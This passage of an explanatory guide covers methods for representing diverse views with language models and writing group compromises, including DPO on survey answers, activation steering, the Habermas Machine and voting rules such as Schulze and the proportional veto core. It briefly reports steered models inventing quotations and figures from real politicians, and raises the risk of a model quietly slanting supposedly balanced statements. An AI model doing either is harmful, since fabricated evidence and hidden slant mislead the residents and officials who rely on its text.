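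A single sycophancy score would have hidden many of these changes, because they often went in opposite directions. In nine of the 52 DPO models, the average of the seven measures barely changed, even though at least one measure moved by more than a standard deviation.

Some of these changes may come from the models applying a group's norms to a new setting, rather than from sycophancy. One Reddit writer had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, then argued with his supervisor about his lunch break. The Democrat-trained model blamed the employer, and the Republican-trained model pointed to workplace policies. The most similar question in the training data asked whether people had reduced their hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. This similarity doesn't prove that the question caused the replies. Similarly, a model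 trained to speak for the thirty might take a drivers' view of parking charges, even though nobody asked them about parking. A council that trains such a model should use it only to draft the version, and use an unsteered model to answer residents' questions.

### How the most common answer erases dissent

Training on a group's most common answer leaves out disagreement within the group by design. Suppose 14 of the thirty mainly fear lost trade, nine need to drive relatives to appointments, and seven expect traffic to move into the side streets. If the council built its training pairs from these reasons as Zhao and colleagues built theirs from survey answers, every chosen reply would argue from trade. Supervised fine-tuning would never show the model the other two reasons. DPO would show them only in rejected replies, which would teach the model to avoid the reasons that matter most to 16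 of the thirty.

More training would make this worse, because the model with the lowest loss always argues from trade. The usual score wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model could match the most common answer every time and never express the views of those 16 people. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards disagreement within groups, including answers that large minorities chose. They also left out survey respondents who leaned towards neither party and put divorced and widowed people in one group.

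In this experiment, GPT-OSS-120B wrote the arguments for the conclusions that the groups supplied. A model trained this way can therefore support a group's conclusion with reasons that few of the group's members hold.

Some of the methods that Wu and Bodhwani survey aim for distributional pluralism and train on the full spread of a group's answers. This preserves dissent only across many texts. But a version is a single text that must include all three reasons, and a user can ask for that directly in a prompt containing the thirty statements.

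### Training a model to reason from a viewpoint

Models often solve mathematical problems better when they write out their reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested whether this technique also helps a model answer from a given viewpoint, using two multiple-choice tasks. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model decides whether a value, such as the right to life, supports or opposes an action, such as stealing food to feed orphans, or does neither. In OpinionQA, it predicts a US group's most common answer.

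They trained some models on the correct answers alone and others on answers with reasoning, which came either from people or from GPT-4.1 mini. They also tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B, with the larger GPT-4.1 for comparison, was:

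| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for reasoning, no training | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | not available |
| Fine-tuning on model-written reasoning | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| RLVR | 81.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompt asking for reasoning | 76.5% | 66.3% |

RLVR also performed best with Qwen2.5 7B. It needed only 10–20% of the training examples to match the other training methods on Value Kaleidoscope, and 25–30% on OpinionQA. Reasoning did not help by itself, since fine-tuning on model-written reasoning did slightly worse than fine-tuning on answers alone.

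RLVR needs a lot of computing and a stock of questions with known answers. Repeating all the experiments would take an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. RLVR also produced reasoning that was harder to follow. On OpinionQA, another model worked out the intended answer from the reasoning alone 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the model trained on model-written reasoning. The researchers found phrases such as "on the other hand" in all 20 unclear cases they sampled. Weighing both sides may be a good way to reach an answer, but residents who want the street kept open would not accept it as a statement of their case.

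OpinionQA again counts the group's most common answer as correct, so higher accuracy doesn't make a model better at representing dissent within the group. The GPT-4.1 result is more useful for most organisers, because it shows a general model from 2025 coming within two points of a small model fine-tuned for the task, using only a prompt. Current models are much stronger.

### Separate models for separate communities

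A developer can also give each community its own model. In Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, each small model learns from one community's writing and comments on the question. A larger main model then uses the comments. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for each form of pluralism. The main model can summarise all the comments (Overton), work from a single one (steerable), or combine the answers into overall proportions (distributional). The main model only reads text, so it can be a commercial product whose weights are secret.

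This method requires training and running a whole pool of models. It typically fails when none of the small models expresses the view that is needed, because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, no way of weighting the comments can restore a missing view. The thirty opponents haven't written enough to train a model of their own, so the main model would have to use a comment from some broader community's model.

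The results so far don't justify the resources that Modular Pluralism needs. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan report that, with Llama 3 8B as the main model, it scored 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope, barely above the 62.4% the same model reached with a reasoning prompt. On a set of health questions, Zheng and colleagues found that six of seven main models covered fewer values with the pool than without it. Both teams were promoting rival methods. Modular Pluralism does have one advantage over RLVR, since it can handle a new kind of question without a set of known answers.

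### Changing the activations

Activation steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The developer adds a fixed list, v, multiplied by a strength, α:

h′ = h + αv

To find v for the thirty, the developer could run the model on many questions twice, once with an instruction to argue for keeping the street open and once with a neutral instruction. The average difference between the two sets of activations is v. Other methods take the direction along which the two sets differ most, or train a simple classifier to tell them apart. All of these methods take little compute once the developer has the weights, and the developer can adjust the strength smoothly. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) showed that they can also shift a model's political leanings in several languages.

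VISPA, Zheng and colleagues' system, picks the six most relevant of 31 values for each question, steers one draft towards each, and gives the drafts to a main model, which writes the final answer. On the health questions, with Llama 2 7B as the main model, VISPA's answers covered 35.9% of the relevant values, compared with 23.1% for a method based on persona prompts. VISPA had no advantage when the task was to answer from one requested viewpoint, with 37.3% accuracy against 37.7% on a general benchmark using Llama 2 13B. The technique therefore looks more useful for finding a range of views than for stating a particular one.

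Steering can fail because v contains more than the view it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and one for utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on welfare. They scored three models' replies from 0 to 1 on how far each reply applied each framework. An instruction to use one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by between 0.75 and 1. The two vectors moved both scores in the same direction, and their effects differed by a few hundredths at most. Sometimes they produced the same reply word for word. Most of each vector was a general push towards applying some ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had different effects, so the problem doesn't affect every pair. But a vector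 for "opponents of closure" might mainly make the text more argumentative.

Steering towards several values at once creates a similar problem. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured the overlap between directions and used it to correct the steering strengths. If the directions for trade and accessibility each have length 1 and their overlap is 0.7, a push of 1 towards trade also pushes the model 0.7 towards accessibility. To push only towards trade, the correction applies 1.96 of the trade direction and −1.37 of the accessibility direction. The push towards trade is then 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1, and towards accessibility it is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0.

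The arithmetic is exact, but the effect on the text was modest. On climate questions with Llama 3.2 3B, judges compared each steered reply with an unsteered one. With the correction, they found that the steered reply put more emphasis on the intended value in 56.8% of comparisons and on the other values in 42.9%. The gap between these figures was 14.0 points, up from 5.9 without the correction.

The most serious failure for a public body is invented evidence. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B, then pushed the model along it on 150 political prompts. This could reverse the model's position, but the model also made up quotations from real politicians. Even the weakest push to the right produced one from a Republican congressman, with a figure for a tax increase. An invented quotation from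 the head of the local traders' association in a version for the thirty could discredit the whole exercise. Tam didn't measure how often the model invented things, and small models also do so without steering. Still, the high-street prompt can explicitly forbid quotations and figures, which a vector can't do.

### Restoring variety in general

Other methods make a model's answers more varied without aiming at a particular view. The simplest is to ask in a single prompt for, say, five different answers with a probability for each. The model can then avoid repeating its earlier answers, which it can't do across five separate conversations. Requesting several answers that represent diverse values worked well for Zhang, Milli and colleagues, as the earlier comparison with repeated sampling showed. The probabilities need more caution because, as Wu and Bodhwani warn, a model's stated percentages,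 how often it gives each answer over many attempts, and the probabilities it computes internally are different quantities. None of them measures how many residents hold each view.

Spectrum Tuning changes the model itself. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks with many acceptable answers, such as giving one person's opinions or writing poems in a set form. Each training example contains a task description followed by several answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. It predicts the first answer best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description, and later answers best by adjusting to the earlier ones.

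The trained models did better than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models, and often slightly better than the raw models. On new multiple-choice tasks, they predicted answers with a lower loss than the raw models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their top choice was no more accurate in most of these, so the gain came mainly from more realistic probabilities. The method needs the model's weights and a large collection of data, so developers would have to do the training. A council would benefit from being able to choose a model trained this way, but it would still have to specify the thirty's view.

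Dierking and colleagues propose a way for developers to set the mix of views directly. The developer chooses target shares, q, and training penalises the model for moving away from them while it learns from the usual rewards. In theory, each view s ends up with a share

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a

where p_RLHF(s) is its share after ordinary training and a, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. Say that ordinary training leads a model to favour some form of closure 99% of the time, and the target is the town's split of 70 to 30. At a = 0.5 the model would favour closure 94% of the time, and at a = 0.9 it would do so 77% of the time. In two early tests with a Llama 3 model, the method moved the mix closer to the target. It relies on another model to judge which view each reply expresses.

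## Writing a compromise by predicting how each person would vote

A text that argues for one camp is unlikely to satisfy the others, so a compromise needs a different method. If the council pasted all hundred residents' statements into a prompt and asked for a text that everyone can accept, the model would determine whose objections matter most, and residents couldn't inspect that choice. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) warns that this can give the model control over the agenda.

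In a more open method, a language model first writes many candidate compromises. A personalised reward model then predicts, from each person's written opinion, how much that person would like each candidate. Finally, a social choice rule, which turns many people's rankings or ratings into one collective choice, selects the winner. The council can publish the rule and debate it before anyone knows which text it will select.

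### Averages and the worst-off person

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested an early form of this method at DeepMind. They put 3,211 people in the UK into groups of four or five and asked them questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each person wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, used these opinions to write 16 candidate compromises for the group, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one.

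To combine the predictions, they used the family of welfare functions described earlier, which has the formula

W_α = [(1/n) × Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α is, as before, the weight on the least satisfied people. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so its limit, the geometric mean, replaces it.

When the system used the plain average, groups preferred its statements more than 70% of the time to those of a Chinchilla model given only a prompt. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, or 60% on topics absent from the training data, though those members were stating their own views, not trying to write a compromise. Bakker and colleagues found that when a question divided a group, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's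 agreement 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% without the selection step.

The statements reflected the particular group's opinions. The researchers sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but thought they were almost as well written.

The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. Groups rated statements that the system had selected by the average, the product or the lowest score. The researchers expected each rule to do best by its own standard, but none did. The only clear difference was that statements selected by the average had higher lowest ratings than statements selected by the lowest score. Bakker and colleagues suspect that selecting by the average already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, so that all three rules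 had similar effects.

### Three statements about the high street

The rules can disagree sharply when the candidates differ more. Suppose the council has three statements. X proposes full closure. Y proposes keeping the street open. Z proposes closure with exemptions for disabled drivers, people driving a relative who can't walk far, and early deliveries. Residents rate them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

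| | The 60 (full closure) | The 30 (keep open) | The 10 (closure with access) | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: full closure | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Z: closure with exemptions | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Y: keep open | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1 |

Z wins on all three measures. If Z is chosen over X, each of the sixty loses two points, for a total loss of 120. Each of the thirty gains four points and each of the ten gains three, for a combined gain of 150. Z is also the only statement that everyone at least somewhat agrees with.

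Rankings make X the winner instead. X beats Z by 60 residents to 40, and it beats Y by 70 to 30 because the ten prefer closure to leaving the street open. Rankings don't show that the sixty would be fairly content with Z while the thirty strongly reject X.

In the 2022 experiment, one model wrote all the candidates from the same opinions, so most of them were probably similar to Z. Any sensible rule will choose a compromise if every candidate is one. A council that includes X and Y among the candidates can't assume the rule will matter as little as it did in that experiment.

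Averages also have weaknesses, because one resident's 5 may not mean the same as another's and people can gain by exaggerating. If the sixty lowered their rating of Z from 5 to 4, its average would fall to 4.6 and X would win. Under the lowest-rating rule, a single resident could remove Z's advantage by rating it 1. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the difficulty of comparing ratings and the incentive to exaggerate as drawbacks of welfare functions. The team's later system, the Habermas Machine, uses rankings.

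### The Habermas Machine step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Each round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Participants have five minutes to write an opinion in private, with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
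2. A version of Chinchilla, trained further on statements that earlier participants rated highly, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidates.
3. A personalised reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each participant would rank the 16.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
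5. Participants read these finalists, rate them and rank them. The Schulze method picks the group's winner, this time from real votes.
6. Participants write critiques of the winner, again in private.
7. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, using the same simulated election. Participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

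Participants never talk to one another, and they know that an algorithm writes the statements.

Accounts of the system differ on the number of candidates. The original paper gives 16 for each simulated election. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, add that four finalists go to the group, which makes 64 drafts before the first real vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give 32 as an example, while Blair and Larson used four, following the example in the published code. A test with four candidates therefore searches far fewer drafts than the original system did.

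The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs. As in DPO, the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the chance of preferring one text to the other, but here each score also depends on the person's written opinion. A score difference of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring statement, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

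### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The method first compares every pair of statements. If one statement beats each of the others, as X does in the high-street example, it wins. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) proves this and many other properties, and reports that more than 200 organisations use the method.

Sometimes the comparisons run in a circle, so that every statement loses to another. Suppose instead that 40 residents rank the three statements X, Z, Y, and 35 rank them Z, Y, X. The other 25, who think exemptions would be impossible to enforce, rank them Y, X, Z. X now beats Z by 65 to 35, Z beats Y by 75 to 25, and Y beats X by 60 to 40. The margins are 30, 50 and 20.

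The Schulze method breaks the circle by counting indirect wins. A path is a chain of wins leading from one statement to another, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain, as *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on a related voting method, explains. X beats Z by 30 and Z beats Y by 50, so the strongest path from X to Y has a strength of 30. The strongest path from Y to X is the direct win, with a strength of 20, so X finishes above Y. X also finishes above Z, by 30 to 20, and wins.

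Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, which has a property called independence of clones that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. This is useful when one model writes every candidate statement. If residents could name only their favourite, three almost identical drafts of X might get 20 votes each, and Y would win with 30. Under the Schulze method, each draft of X beats Y by 70 to 30, so Y can't win.

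Chooi and colleagues point out that this protection covers only clones that every voter treats alike. Drafts that are merely similar can still change the result unpredictably. Chooi and colleagues also criticise the method as majoritarian.

### Did groups prefer the statements?

Across their experiments, Tessler and colleagues worked with 5,734 UK participants, mostly in groups of up to five. To compare the system with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a generous bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

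The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements. Even after the researchers adjusted for length, participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The mediators were motivated amateurs, and this experiment had no critiques or revisions, so it shows only that the system wrote slightly better first drafts than they did, and wrote them in seconds. It didn't compare the system with an experienced facilitator who can ask questions.

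Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the statements' quality. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, or on whether they included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In the main experiments, which had 1,692 people across three cohorts, participants chose the revised statement over the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. People might favour a later text simply because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements drew on them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques, which suggests that the content of the critiques improved them.

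### Did people move closer together?

Before and after the discussions, participants rated a one-line position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high." Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the main cohorts. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

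The group statements seem to have contributed to this convergence. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change. An AI may not have to write the statements, though. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, while the minority grew in only 20% to 26%. Repeatedly reading statements that favoured the majority probably didn't cause this difference, because the researchers found no link between the share of such statements and how far people moved towards the majority. Participants reported no change in their view after 60% of rounds.

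### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from an online research platform. For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people who reflected the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike most real assemblies, this one had no expert evidence or fact-finding.

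Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier cohorts had, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
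| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could be due to chance.

Shifts like these would be worrying if a political slant in the model had caused them. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards agreeing with a position also moved further towards it, and found no significant relationship. This is only limited reassurance, because the estimate was positive, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the check covered only which side a statement leaned towards. A model could also influence people by giving one side better arguments in a text that looks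 balanced.

### Which part of the system matters most?

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. From ablations of the Habermas Machine, Tessler, Evans and colleagues conclude that the simulated election (the reward model and the voting rule together) contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

In the 2022 system, by contrast, training the writing model helped more than selecting among its drafts. On familiar topics, Bakker and colleagues found that training raised agreement by 0.40 on their statistical scale, while selecting the best of 16 drafts added 0.12. On new topics, the gains were 0.35 and 0.26. The two systems used different reward models and selection rules, so their results don't contradict each other. They do suggest that a council shouldn't rely on selection alone to make up for poor drafts.

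Both teams found that training on people's real judgements could make up for using an older or smaller model. The Habermas Machine's version of Chinchilla, a 2022 model, outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. In the earlier study, from 2022, a trained system with 1.4 billion parameters beat a prompted one with 70 billion about three quarters of the time. But such training needs thousands of participants, and the 2022 study cost about £46,000. Current models are much stronger than those in either study, so a council could reasonably start by prompting one to write the candidates and predict the rankings. It would need to check the predictions against some residents' real rankings before trusting them.

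Blair and Larson rebuilt the Habermas Machine in 2025 by prompting Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with a method that accounts for fairness as it generates the text. Their method, a form of beam search, builds the text a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it keeps the four unfinished texts that best suit the least satisfied person. It measures how well a text suits a person by the probability that Llama would write the same text when prompted with that person's opinion.

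They scored each finished statement by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, and used the score for the least satisfied person. Lower scores are better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search averaged 2.87, the rebuilt machine 9.67 and the original machine's statements 15.69. The comparison favours beam search, which optimised almost exactly this score. It also puts the original statements at a disadvantage because a different model wrote them. Nobody asked people to rate the statements, and in a separate test Llama's probabilities matched people's ratings only loosely.

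### How much weight did minorities get?

Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to estimate how far each group statement leaned towards the minority. For every question, they embedded a plain yes, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a plain no. They then scored each opinion and group statement by its position along the line between the two embeddings. The scores for opinions correlated at 0.64 with the writers' own ratings, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in stance.

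The researchers then fitted a regression that treats the score of a group statement, s, as a weighted average of the members' scores, o₁ to o₅:

s = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. The researchers estimated this sum separately for each kind of split, such as four to one or three to two, and averaged the results.

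Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions all scored 1 and the minority's all scored 0, the first statement would score 0.71 and the revised one 0.64. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, that this prompts the minority to object, and that the revision takes account of their objections.

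This is good evidence that the system didn't routinely ignore minorities, but the weights are averages and, as Chooi and colleagues note, guarantee nothing for any particular group. The line also measures only how far a text is for or against a position. On closing the high street, the ten who want access would count as part of a majority of seventy, so a statement could drop the passes for disabled drivers and keep the same score. A vague statement could land near the middle without including anything the minority asked for. The extra weight in the text also didn't bring the minority more supporters, since participants' own views still moved more often towards the majority.

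### From five people to a hundred

With a hundred residents and 16 candidates, the reward model has to make 1,600 predictions from short texts. Small errors can change the winner. If the model wrongly predicted that eleven of the sixty residents who prefer X preferred Z, Z would win the simulated election by 51 to 49. The residents' real vote could correct this only if X was also a finalist.

Errors may also affect some people more than others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes, and asking for more detail when the model is unsure. A council could do both cheaply. For example, asking the man who drives his mother to the chemist about exemptions might show that he opposes closure less firmly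 than he seemed to.

The Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing a diverse set of candidates, and only prevented exact duplicates. Tessler, Evans and colleagues think the set should ideally reflect the range of opinion in the group. For the high street, the council could ask for some drafts that start from each camp's position, including that of the ten.

Participants may also try to influence the outcome by misstating their opinions. The system assumes they are sincere, which was a safer assumption in an experiment than it would be in a town where traders could lose money. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how strategic participants would behave and how to detect that behavior.

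A larger group also makes the result harder to check. A council officer can compare a statement with five opinions but not easily with a thousand, and a statement written to win approval from so many people may be short and bland. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose working in stages, where small groups each agree on a statement and the system then looks for common ground between the groups. Residents could inspect the result at every stage.

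They have not tested this, and it carries a risk for small minorities. If the council divided the hundred residents at random into twenty tables of five, about 58% of the tables would include none of the ten who want closure with access. Most of the remaining tables would have only one of the ten, who would have to make the case alone.

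## Protecting the minority's say in a single compromise

In the high-street example with three statements, the Schulze method picks full closure because it wins every head-to-head vote, although the thirty opponents rate it 1 out of 7. Chooi and colleagues consider such a rule unsuitable for finding common ground. If more than half the voters rank one set of statements above all the others, the winner always comes from that set, however strongly the other voters object.

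The Habermas Machine's minority weights can't be used to answer this objection, because they are averages. The mean weight would be 0.36 if the minority's weight was 0.72 in half the groups and zero in the rest. A council runs its consultation once, so it needs a rule that protects a minority however people vote. Chooi and colleagues suggest one that the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981.

### The proportional veto core

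Moulin's rule gives each coalition (a group of voters with a shared objection) blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition of 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. The statements that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

Suppose a model writes ten equally likely drafts about the high street, and the members of each camp rank them alike:

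| Coalition | Share of drafts it must prefer | Number out of ten | Drafts it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 (full closure) | More than 40% | 5 | Its five least favourite |
| The 30 (keep open) | More than 70% | 8 | Its two least favourite |
| The 10 (closure with access) | More than 90% | 10 | None |

If the thirty all rank eight of the ten drafts above full closure, they block it, because 80% exceeds the required 70%. The group of ten can never block a draft alone, because they would have to prefer more than 90% of the drafts to it, and at most nine of the ten drafts (90%) can rank above it.

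Writing more drafts would help the ten, because the number of drafts determines whether a group of this size has a veto. With twenty equally likely drafts, they could block the one they like least, since the other nineteen make up 95% of the probability. With a hundred, they could block nine.

A finite set of equally likely drafts always contains at least one that nobody can block. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of statements, though, and the core of an infinite set can be empty. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε. A coalition T blocks a statement if all its members prefer a set of statements S to it, and

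μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the probability that the model writes a statement from S, |T| is the size of the coalition and n is the number of voters. At ε = 0.1, the thirty would need to prefer more than 80% of the drafts to full closure, so eight out of ten would no longer be enough. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it, and a lower value means better common ground.

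### Finding a statement that nobody can block

The algorithm is simple enough to run at a town hall meeting. The model writes a batch of drafts. The organiser picks a resident at random, asks which draft they like least and deletes it. The organiser repeats this with another random pick until one draft remains.

The thirty will make about 30% of the deletions, which gives them power in proportion to their numbers. On their turn, each of them deletes a draft they like less than the eventual survivor. This leaves too few drafts that all thirty could prefer to the survivor, so they can't block it. The same argument applies to any other coalition among the people the organiser asked.

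The result holds for a whole population only if the sample of drafts and residents is large. The number of drafts and questions grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, Chooi and colleagues' formula gives about 10,800 drafts and as many questions, whether the population is a town of 20,000 or a country of 60 million. Chooi and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Thirty random drafts have a 95% chance of including a statement within the tolerance, but the difficulty lies in recognising it.

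Residents can't pick a least favourite from thousands of texts, but they can compare two at a time. Starting from twenty drafts, the procedure takes at most 190 comparisons, shared among up to nineteen people. Chance matters more with fewer drafts. The probability that none of the ten gets a turn is about 14% with twenty drafts and 39% with ten. A council could avoid this by giving each camp its share of the turns.

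### Whose drafts set the standard?

Chooi and colleagues contrast the veto core with the Schulze method using a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Under the veto core, any group larger than 1% of the voters can block the insult, because its members all prefer the other 99% of what the model writes. Suppose the Habermas Machine draws 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, and voters see no difference between the neutral ones. The Schulze method treats the neutral statements as copies of a single option, so the insult wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

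The veto core's protection depends on what the model tends to write, and that can also work against a minority. Chooi and colleagues suggest, as one option, picking residents at random and having the model write a draft from each one's perspective. If every draft just stated that resident's position, about 60% of the drafts would call for full closure. The sixty residents who want full closure would prefer all of those drafts to any other. That is more than the 40% they need to block a draft, so they could block all the others. The veto core would then produce the same result as a majority vote.

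In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues reduced this risk by asking for statements that bridge different views. They also suggest using a base model, which has had no assistant training, because such models seem more politically moderate. They acknowledge that voters must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. For the high street, the council should publish the prompt and how many drafts start from each position before anyone votes.

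### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on six US policy topics, with GPT-5 mini playing the voters. For each trial they drew 100 personas from a set of 815 invented adults. The model wrote a statement for each persona and ranked all 100 statements as that persona would. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements, and the researchers then calculated its winner's critical ε among all 100. On abortion, the most divisive topic, the results were:

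| Rule | Mean critical ε | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption (picks from the core) | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.008 | 0.143 |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.143 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.087 | 0.334 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.310 |

The veto rule did best on all six topics. Schulze's average was also low, and the critical ε was below 0.01 in three quarters of its abortion trials. Its bad cases were rare but serious. Near the 99th percentile, a coalition exceeded the ordinary blocking threshold by 14 percentage points. This supports the objection to relying on averages, but it doesn't suggest that the Habermas Machine routinely overrode minorities. Borda, which is much easier to explain to residents, did slightly better than Schulze on average.

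The researchers also asked a GPT model to write its own compromise. With mixed voters, it did well even when given only the topic, averaging 0.010 on abortion. When all the voters were conservative, the average rose to 0.278, worse than the 0.175 for a statement picked at random. Adding descriptions of 20 voters lowered the average to 0.107, still far above the veto rule's 0.001. A compromise that a model writes without local information can evidently be wrong for a particular town, so the model needs to be given what residents wrote.

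No real people took part in these trials, and the same model wrote and ranked the statements. But the rules finished in the same order on rankings by real people, including some from the Habermas Machine's participants, which makes the comparison between the rules more credible.

### Fairness in every word

The veto core chooses between finished drafts, whereas Blair and Larson try to make the text fair as the model writes it. The possible texts form a tree in which each branch adds a word or part of a word. They prompt a model with one person's opinion and multiply the probabilities it gives to each branch on the path to a finished text. The product is that person's value for the text.

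In one example, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. The opening "invest in clean energy" has a value of 0.7 for both. Continuing with "a diverse portfolio" multiplies this by 0.8 for the first person and 0.9 for the second, giving 0.56 and 0.63. A continuation that favours solar gives 0.49 and 0.14. Egalitarian search looks for the path with the highest value for the least satisfied person, so it chooses the diverse portfolio.

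Blair and Larson can prove fairness only for a lottery over texts. They choose the probabilities that maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected value. Suppose seventy residents want some form of street closure and thirty oppose it, and each group values its own draft at 1 and the other group's at 0. The best lottery picks the closure draft 70% of the time and the opponents' draft 30% of the time. If the model adds a compromise worth 0.6 to everyone, the best lottery picks the compromise 75% of the time and the closure draft 25% of the time. The compromise becomes certain only if it is worth at least 0.7 to everyone.

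This lottery is in the ex-ante core, meaning that before the draw, no coalition could do better by taking its share of the probability and assigning it to texts of its choice. In the example with the compromise, the thirty have an expected value of 0.45, whereas they would get only 0.3 if they assigned their 30% share to their own draft. But a town adopts one text, and if the draw produces full closure, the guarantee doesn't help the thirty.

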